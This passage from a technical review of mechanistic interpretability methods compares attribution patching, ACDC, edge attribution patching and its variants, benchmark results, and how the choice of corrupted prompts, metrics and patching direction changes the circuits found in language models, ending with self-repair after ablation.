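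A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. For the 120,000 patches in GPT-2 XL, this is 30,000 times faster. Nanda acknowledged that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the important heads.

The method extends easily to connections between components. Multiplying the change in an earlier component's output by the gradient at a later component's input estimates the effect of patching the connection between them. A single matrix multiplication can compute these estimates for many pairs.

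Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. They matched well for head outputs, queries, keys, values, attention weights and most whole layers, but poorly for the first MLP layer and the full residual stream. He had expected the estimates to be almost exact for residual stream patches near the end of the model, since little computation follows them.

LayerNorm explains much of this failure. It rescales the stream to a fixed size, so lengthening the stream without changing its direction has no effect on the output, and the gradient along that direction is zero. The problem is small when patching a single head, because its output usually points in a very different direction from the whole stream. A patch that replaces the entire stream can have a large component along the stream's direction, which the estimate does not include.

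Nanda recommended using the method to find candidates, which the researcher would then check with real patching. The researcher can rule out a false positive with only one extra pass, but may never check a false negative.

### How saturated attention hides an important head

An invented head shows how a false negative can arise. Suppose the head attends from the last token to either "Mary" or "John" and copies the name. Let $s$ be its attention score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". With only two positions, the softmax gives "Mary" a weight of

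$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose also that the logit difference is $6\sigma(s) - 3$, so it is 3 if the head attends only to "Mary" and −3 if it attends only to "John".

In the corrupted run, $s$ is −6. The weight on "Mary" is 0.0025 and the logit difference is −2.985. Patching in the clean query raises $s$ to 6 and the logit difference to 2.985, so the true effect is 5.97. The gradient at the corrupted value is

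$$6\,\sigma(-6)\,(1 - \sigma(-6)) \approx 0.0148$$

and the change in $s$ is 12, so attribution patching gives an effect of 0.18. This is about 3% of the true value, for a head whose query reverses the model's answer. The attention is saturated, meaning that the weight is so close to zero that a small change in the score barely affects it.

The estimate works well when attention shifts only moderately. If $s$ goes from −0.5 to 0.5, the true effect is 1.47 and the estimate is 1.41. If $s$ rises from 0, where the curve is steepest, to 6, the true effect is about 3 and the estimate is 9, an error that real patching would quickly correct.

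### ACDC, step by step

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search while still using real patching. They divided circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour with its prompts and metric, choosing how finely to divide the model, and patching repeatedly to remove whatever isn't needed. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the last step.

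ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output, and researchers can split each head into its query, key and value. An edge connects each component to every later one that reads its output. The search then works as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompts and save the activations. Begin with the full graph.
2. Start at the output and move backwards through the layers, so that each component comes up only after all the components that read from it.
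3. At each component, take one incoming edge at a time. Replace what it carries with the corrupted value, keep all earlier removals in place, and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. If the predictions have moved away from the full model's by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

In step 4, ACDC usually measures the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

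$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) = \sum_t G(t) \ln \frac{G(t)}{H(t)}$$

where $G(t)$ and $H(t)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the pruned graph assign to token $t$. The divergence is zero if the two agree on every token. For example, with $\tau$ = 0.05, an edge goes if removing it raises the divergence from 0.20 to 0.23, and stays if removing it raises the divergence to 0.28. The threshold applies to each removal separately, so the total can end up far above $\tau$.

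The backward order saves work because a component with no remaining outgoing edges cannot affect the output, so its incoming edges can be removed too.

Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence to logit difference because a pruned graph can have a larger logit difference than the full model. Some of their IOI graphs had a logit difference above 15, several times that of GPT-2. Such graphs describe GPT-2 poorly because they favor the correct name more strongly than it does.

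### What ACDC recovered

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 belong to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they cover all five types of component in it. But that circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. The run used the task's own probability difference as its metric instead of the KL divergence.

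The IOI experiment used 50 sentences from a single template. With $\tau$ = 0.0575, ACDC found a graph with nine heads, all of which are in the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues. The run took eight minutes on an A100 GPU. The nine heads can complete the task, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they include any previous token heads.

No negative name movers appeared at that threshold. With $\tau$ lowered to 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges and found both the previous token heads and the negative name movers, along with heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When ACDC maximised the logit difference instead, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold, because removing a head that lowers the logit difference raises the score.

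Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the edges of a published circuit from all other edges across a range of thresholds. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than with the KL divergence, but 0.59 and 0.46 with each task's own metric. It was therefore more sensitive to the choice of metric than an automatic method should be. The successful greater-than run used the task's own metric, which did worse overall.

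ACDC can also miss parts of a circuit. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the other still produces the answer, and then keeps the second.

The docstring study shows why software for editing single connections was useful. Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed 37 connections between the heads in their circuit but lacked the software to test them. The ACDC paper, which Heimersheim co-wrote, did test them. The full model's mean logit difference was 0.48, but the 37-edge graph scored −1.6, meaning it preferred wrong argument names. ACDC's own 34-edge graph did no better, at −1.7, while its 258-edge graph reached 0.58. The proposed circuit included many of the right heads, but its 37 connections couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

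Conmy and colleagues built their public code on TransformerLens and ran one neuron-level experiment with separate software. Their program saved a lot of labour but still required someone to supply matched prompts and a metric, so it suited the kind of task the tutorials already taught. Researchers judged the new methods by comparing their results with circuits that people had found by hand in such tasks. Conmy and colleagues warned that these hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit some important ones.

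### Edge attribution patching

The ACDC comparison already included a gradient method close to attribution patching, adapted from earlier work on removing unneeded attention heads. This method scored whole components and did worse than ACDC with the KL divergence on all three language tasks. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, got much better results by scoring edges between components instead. Their project grew out of a prototype from an ARENA hackathon.

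Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives each edge the score

$$\left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} \right|$$

where $e$ is what the edge carries and $L$ is the metric. It then sorts the scores and keeps the top $k$ edges. The gradient comes from the clean run, the reverse of Nanda's version, because the method estimates the effect of corrupting each edge.

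EAP can't use the KL divergence in this form. Before any edge changes, the patched model's predictions are identical to the original model's, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task metrics such as the logit difference.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, docstrings and greater-than, again treating the hand-made circuits as correct. EAP did best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the other. EAP also needed far less compute. They wrote that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but this seems to be a mistake. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows roughly quadratically.

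EAP's success is odd because its estimates were inaccurate. In the small docstring model, they explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects ($R^2$ = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. EAP may have succeeded partly because choosing the top $k$ edges requires only a reasonable ranking. Agreement with an imperfect hand-made circuit also isn't a precise test. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, so Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then ACDC.

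### Two sources of false negatives, and AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for important components that attribution patching misses. They traced many of these failures to saturated attention, as in the invented head above, and others to effects that nearly cancel. Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each cause.

For saturated attention, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. The estimate for a query becomes

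$$(w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is the head's attention weights and $w_{\text{patched}}$ combines the corrupted query with the clean keys. Patching a key works similarly. For the invented head, the change in weight is 0.995 and the gradient with respect to the weight is 6, which gives the correct effect of 5.97. The patching direction doesn't matter in that symmetric example. All queries and keys together need less extra computation than two forward passes.

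Cancellation occurs when a component affects the answer by several routes in opposite directions. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its effect through a later layer is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component looks only a tenth as important as it is.

The fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and then averages the absolute estimates. If the model in the example has 12 layers, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by the number of layers minus one, so the final score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)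 / 11 = 0.10. The component no longer looks negligible, though the score matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example.

In one set of tests on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the softmax fix accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. Many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose patches changed attention a lot. GradDrop recovered fewer components. Two of the most prominent had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, a clear sign of cancellation. GradDrop also takes more compute than the softmax fix because it adds a backward pass for every layer.

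AtP\* still produces only a list of candidates. Kramár and colleagues verify them by actual patching, in order of estimated effect, then patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. Attribution patching outperformed the other fast methods they tried, and AtP\* improved on it further.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

Instead of correcting the softmax separately, integrated gradients measure the slope at several points between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues applied this idea to EAP in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), in a method known as EAP-IG. In the notation of the first derivation, the estimate becomes

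$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient at the $k$-th of $Z$ intermediate points.

For the invented head, five evenly spaced points between the two extremes are $s$ = −4.8, −2.4, 0, 2.4 and 4.8. The slope is small at the outer points but reaches 1.5 in the middle. The five slopes average 0.502, so the estimate is 12 × 0.502 = 6.03, which is 1% above the true effect. The estimate from the corrupted run's gradient alone was 0.18.

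The version by Hanna and colleagues, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the model's input from one prompt to the other in $Z$ steps and needs one set of passes per step. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, moves the internal activations layer by layer, so the number of passes also grows with the number of layers. Five steps on GPT-2 small take roughly 5 sets of passes with the first version and 60 with the second, both far fewer than patching 33,000 edges requires.

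### How the methods rank

Early comparisons mostly used the same few hand-made circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. It keeps IOI in GPT-2 small as a test case and adds arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions from the ARC dataset. It also adds three newer models: Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). GPT-2 small is tested only on IOI because it can hardly do the other tasks.

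For a circuit $C$, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Each method has to produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. One score, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under $f$ and rewards circuits that do the task well. The other, the circuit-model distance, is the area between $f$ and 1, so it also penalises overshooting, and lower is better. Some of the distances are:

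| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

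Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average by both scores, but its lead over plain EAP is small. Across the eleven combinations of task and model in their main results, the mean distance is about 0.07 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.08 for EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG-activations. Averaging the gradient helped a lot on IOI in Qwen-2.5, but plain EAP did slightly better on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1. The main comparison doesn't include ACDC or AtP\*.

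The leading methods (exact patching, EAP and both versions of EAP-IG) all score 0.02 or 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, although they differ widely on other tasks. A researcher who tested a new method only on IOI, the traditional example, could easily miss its weaknesses.

Exact patching came first on that example but did badly on both Qwen-2.5 tasks where it could be run. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because the method is so slow. Another possible reason is that exact patching tests one edge at a time, which doesn't predict the effect of removing many together.

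The distance score is a weak measure of how well a method finds very small circuits, because it measures area on a linear scale of circuit size, and circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges take up only a twentieth of that scale. The hand-made IOI circuit has 1,041 edges in the ACDC version, or about 3% of the total. A method could therefore score well without finding a good circuit as small as the ones researchers usually try to explain.

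The poor results for whole components also depend partly on the scoring. Each included component counts as all of its outgoing edges, so these circuits count as large even when they contain few components.

### After the first benchmark results

Researchers have continued to modify EAP. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) keeps EAP's edge scores but replaces ordinary backpropagation with a method designed to account for interactions between components. It compares this method with EAP, EAP-IG and others on the benchmark's circuit track. The benchmark was also used for a shared task at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) explores ensembles of circuit-finding methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the original approximation.

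According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical methods, researchers often use attribution scores to rank edges and then confirm the important ones by patching or ablation. This is close to the workflow that Nanda, Syed and Kramár had each recommended. The same approach can rank connections between learned features, which gives attribution graphs.

These methods have also spread beyond the original circuit tasks. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses attribution methods to study anchoring, in which an earlier value pulls a later estimate towards it. This task has no obvious pair of right and wrong names, so the study checks that its metric tracks the behaviour before using it to find a circuit.

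## How prompts, metrics and patching direction change the result, 2023 to 2024

A patching search, manual or automated, starts from a pair of prompts and a metric. By 2023, researchers were choosing these in different ways. Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts with random noise and measured the probability of the right answer, while Wang and colleagues swapped names and measured the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda repeated several published experiments with different choices to see how much the results depended on them. To their knowledge, nobody had studied this systematically.

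### Random noise or a similar token

Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the vectors of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. Symmetric token replacement swaps the key tokens for similar ones of the same length. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", which changes the right answer from "Paris" to "Kyoto". Noise is easier to apply, but a swap gives the model an ordinary sentence and provides a natural wrong answer for the logit difference.

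To re-test Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 matched pairs from the original prompts and ran them through GPT-2 XL using TransformerLens. They patched five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompts with noise, but this peak hardly stood out when they swapped the subject instead, whichever metric they used. When they varied the number of adjacent layers, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

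Noise can destroy almost all of the model's information about the subject, while a swap preserves what the two subjects share, such as being landmarks in cities. The peak may be lower after a swap because the patch has less to restore, so the lower peak doesn't prove that noise gives the wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda did not claim that the noise results were illusory or inflated. When they tested arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the difference reversed for addition and subtraction, where swapping the numbers gave peaks up to 4 times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

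On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted only the second "John" in the prompt, either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise. They patched each attention head of GPT-2 small over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
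|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

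All of these heads belong to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, but no row contains more than eight of them. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit also requires path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

Head 0.10 is in the wrong column, since Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. It attends from the second "John" to the first, which marks the name as repeated. Noise removes most of this attention. The head is in the first layer and reads the noised vector directly, so the noise has probably broken its normal behaviour.

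The name movers, which copy the answer at the end of the sentence, give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean prompts. After a swap, they work as usual with the roles of the two names exchanged. Under noise, the weight on "Mary" falls to 0.26 and the first "John" gets 0.21. This alone is weak evidence of damage, since a model that can't detect which name is repeated might reasonably attend to both.

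Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally supply the name movers with the name to avoid. Restoring them fully recovered the answer after a name swap, with a normalised effect of 1.04, but the effect was only 0.49 after noise. This suggests that the noise had disrupted more than the information these heads carry, though Zhang and Nanda called their evidence tentative.

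Noise also gave messier results on the greater-than task. With the logit difference, each of the two methods found five helpful heads, and three of them (7.10, 9.1 and 10.4) were the same, so Zhang and Nanda's description of the heads as mostly disjoint is slightly too strong. Under noise, the choice of metric changes the apparent role of head 6.1, which looks harmful by logit difference but helpful by probability.

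### Why probability misses a harmful head

In the table, using a swap with probability as the metric misses head 11.10, one of the two heads that lower the right answer's logit. This is because "Mary" has an average probability of only 0.03 after the swap. Patching in the clean output of 11.10 lowers that probability further, but it can't fall below zero, so the effect can't be lower than −0.03.

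Across all heads, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015. The cut-off for a harmful head was therefore

$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$$

To reach the cut-off, a head would have to lower the average probability from 0.03 to 0.003. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it narrowly missed, even though it removed almost three quarters of the remaining probability.

Under noise, "Mary" still has a probability of about 0.13. If we treat the averages as if they came from a single prompt, the logit change that lowers 0.03 to 0.008 would lower 0.13 to about 0.04. The effect would be −0.09, or four times as large. Unlike a probability, which can't fall below zero, the logit difference has no lower limit.

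Zhang and Nanda also tried replacing all three names with unrelated ones, which lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. They then missed both harmful heads when they measured probability, but still found them with the logit difference. The logit difference is also useful because it isn't affected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head may matter for the sentence, but it doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John".

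The metric also changed the results for factual recall. With swapped subjects, the total effect of the MLP layers at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. The middle tokens therefore had the larger total effect when noise was combined with logit difference, although Meng and colleagues had emphasised the last token.

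### Patching several layers together

Meng and colleagues had restored several adjacent MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, joint patching gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. In most other settings, its peak was at least 20% higher. Patching single layers produced no strong peak in the middle of the model under any combination of corruption and metric.

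Measuring effects in probability can alone make the combined effect of patching several layers larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 5%, and patching each of three layers adds 1 to its logit, whether or not the others are patched. Patching one layer raises the probability to 12.5%, so the three separate effects sum to about 23 percentage points. Patching all three raises it to 51%, an effect of 46 points.

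Zhang and Nanda suggest two further causes. Patching a whole window prevents corrupted information from passing through the layers inside it, and several layers may together carry out a computation that none of them can do alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small. A result from window patching describes the window as a whole, not the layer at its centre.

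The original experiment on factual recall corrupted prompts with noise, measured effects as changes in probability, and patched windows of adjacent layers. Each of these choices made the results look more localised. The middle MLP layers may still be important for recalling facts, but the evidence that recall is concentrated there is weaker than it first appeared.

### Which words to change

No row of the IOI table includes name mover 9.6 or 10.0. In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John". Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric then found all three name movers, while a swap measured by probability found only 9.9. None of the six found the S-inhibition heads, which had been prominent before. Only the logit difference found the two harmful heads, so the KL divergence can miss them too.

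Each change to the prompt traces different information. Changing the second "John" alters which name is repeated, and the S-inhibition heads carry that information. Changing the first two names alters the words that the name mover heads copy. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would see only the part of the circuit that it traces.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise trying several corrupted prompts and noting what each leaves unchanged. For example, changing "John and Mary ... John" to "Mary and John ... Mary" would swap the names but keep the answer in second place, so patching could trace the name but not its position. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions. It notes that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task, and uses one that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes its content.

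### Denoising, noising and two logic gates

Zhang and Nanda always patched clean activations into a corrupted run and left the opposite direction for future work. Heimersheim and Nanda addressed it in a 2024 guide based on their experience with the technique. They argue that denoising (clean into corrupted) and noising (corrupted into clean) are not symmetric.

Suppose component C reads from components A and B. If C is an AND gate, it produces the right output only when both are clean. If C is an OR gate, one clean input is enough.

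| A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong |
| Clean | Corrupted | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | Clean | Wrong | Right |
| Clean | Clean | Right | Right |

Denoising starts with both inputs, A and B, corrupted and restores one. With an AND gate, the output stays wrong, so A and B both look irrelevant. With an OR gate, restoring either one corrects the output. Noising starts with both inputs intact and corrupts one. This makes the AND gate's output wrong but leaves the OR gate's output correct, so noising identifies both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate. In a transformer, a head that depends on an earlier head can act like part of an AND gate, and a head with a backup can act like part of an OR gate.

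Their second example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or the vector of either word prevents the correct completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising the neuron alone restores the completion, but denoising the head alone does nothing because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace".

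A positive denoising result shows that an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that corrupted run. The component may not produce the behaviour alone, since its activation includes the results of earlier computation. A positive noising result shows that the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, so the component is part of the circuit. If noising has no effect, the component may still matter, because a backup could have compensated for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, which would leave about 30% of the original effect visible.

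Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for AND and OR gates in GPT-2 small. They ran ACDC, EAP and a third search method in both the noising and denoising directions. They classified connections found only by noising as parts of AND gates, those found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and those found by both as "adders", whose contributions add up.

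On IOI, removing two connections from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two from an adder did much more damage than removing one. Removing one connection from an OR gate did little damage. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. These results support the guide's reasoning, although the classification is only reliable when both searches return about the same number of connections.

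Searching in both directions also found more complete circuits, since removing them damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. But these circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the circuits' practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

### Choosing a metric

Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed amount in favour of "Mary" changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the other components do. Its effect on probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but raises 15% to about 57%. A probability plot can therefore show a sudden jump at one layer even when the logits rise steadily.

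The guide also lists weaknesses of other metrics. Log probability stops rising once the model is nearly certain, even if the logit continues to grow. Accuracy and rank only change when the answer crosses a threshold, so when several components contribute, these metrics can attribute the whole effect to the one that pushes it across. The correct answer's logit alone can reflect components that raise many logits together.

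The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only disrupts the wrong answer can appear to help, as Nanda warned in 2023. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately. They also recommend calculating several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), a later paper, shows how much metrics can disagree. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the effect of the same ablation was about 2 standard deviations when measured by the model's loss and more than 50 when measured by the correct token's logit. The paper recommends reporting both metrics, along with accuracy.

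### The combined advice and its limits

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between exploring a model and confirming a circuit that someone has already proposed. Together with Zhang and Nanda's recommendations, this gives the following advice:

| Choice | When exploring | When confirming a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompts | Small changes to similar tokens, in several versions | A wide range that varies everything the circuit should track |
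| Components | One at a time, starting with large ones | Everything outside the circuit together |
| Direction | Either, allowing for the gates it can miss | Noising |
| Metric | Logit difference, checked against others | Accuracy is acceptable, and all metrics should agree |

Researchers can still use noise when no similar token exists or the tokens don't line up. But they must tune it carefully, because noise only slightly weaker than in Meng and colleagues' study can let the model recover the right answer.

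All the models Zhang and Nanda tested were decoder-only (they generate text one token at a time) and had at most 6 billion parameters. Heimersheim and Nanda present no new systematic experiments. They warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested, and they describe harmful heads as an unsolved problem because leaving them out can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Nanda co-wrote both papers, so their agreement on the logit difference isn't independent confirmation.

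### What later studies did

*When Attribution Patching Lies* cites both papers on patching's sensitivity to design decisions. Several recent studies closely follow the advice in those two papers. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which examines a transformer that produces mathematical formulas, avoids noise and zero ablation and uses symmetric token replacement as one of its methods. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) patches between matched prompts and measures the logit difference between starting a citation and ending the sentence. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, also usually measures the logit difference in its experiments. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences canonical for IOI-style work.

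Other studies still use probability. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses it to measure the effects of attention heads. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does the same for layers, and treats a fall in the target word's probability as a sign of suppression. If the word is already unlikely, its probability has little room to fall, so this metric could miss suppression there, as it missed head 11.10. These examples don't show which metric is more common overall.

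The advice on direction has had a mixed reception. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score text, offers both directions but calls denoising "the symmetric choice", a description Heimersheim and Nanda warned against.

Researchers also still patch windows of layers. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) patches single layers and windows of two and four layers in a model that reads charts. Its metric compares the log probabilities of two complete answers, which extends the logit difference to numbers longer than one token.

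*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct later test of noise, using models that read images. It compares noise with pairs of real images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. In BLIP and LLaVA, patching with noise showed effects only in the last MLP layers, while patching with image pairs showed them in earlier and middle layers.

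They judged noise unreliable partly because earlier studies had found the middle layers important. This argument is weaker than the comparison itself, because one of the studies they cite, by Meng and colleagues, also used noise.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is a partial counterexample, because the choice of corruption mattered little for most questions. It replaces the image with random pixels, a black square or a white one, then patches the text positions at every layer. For questions about where objects are and how they relate, the model recovers the right answer in about 95% to 97% of cases with each replacement. For recognising objects, the figure is 82% with random pixels and 92% with the plain images. However, all three images are unnatural, and patching every layer at once is much coarser than looking for a peak. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of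 Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise at three standard deviations, but measures the logit difference.

Even with careful choices, patching results vary a good deal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used the logit difference to calculate exact patching scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on IOI. The scores varied widely between sentences of the same task. On greater-than, changing several search settings at once produced many different circuits.

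A model can compute an answer the same way even when the circuits found for it differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, with prompts made of common or rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with one group of tokens generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

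## When a patching result does not support the conclusion drawn from it, 2023 to 2026

A patching result can be accurate and repeatable without supporting the conclusion a researcher draws from it. Ablating a head may leave the answer unchanged even though the head normally produces it, and a patch may change the answer through a pathway the model never otherwise uses. Researchers documented several such failures between 2023 and 2026. A library that reduces an intervention to a few lines of code can make some of these failures more likely, though it often lets researchers check for them in just as few lines.

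### Self-repair after an ablation

Wang and colleagues found that backup heads in GPT-2 small compensated for the ablated name movers, and guessed that dropout during training was the cause. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

"The Hydra Effect" measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's chosen token, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts. The total effect should be at least as large, because ablation removes both the layer's direct contribution and its input to later layers. In most layers it was smaller. In one example, ablating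 attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the chosen token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues wrote that their result disproves the hypothesis that dropout causes self-repair. The result shows that self-repair can occur without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

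Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta \text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it changes the direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

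Many later-layer heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair, meaning that the model compensated when a head was ablated. This compensation was usually incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be almost full on one token and negligible on another, and on some tokens the ablation improved the prediction.

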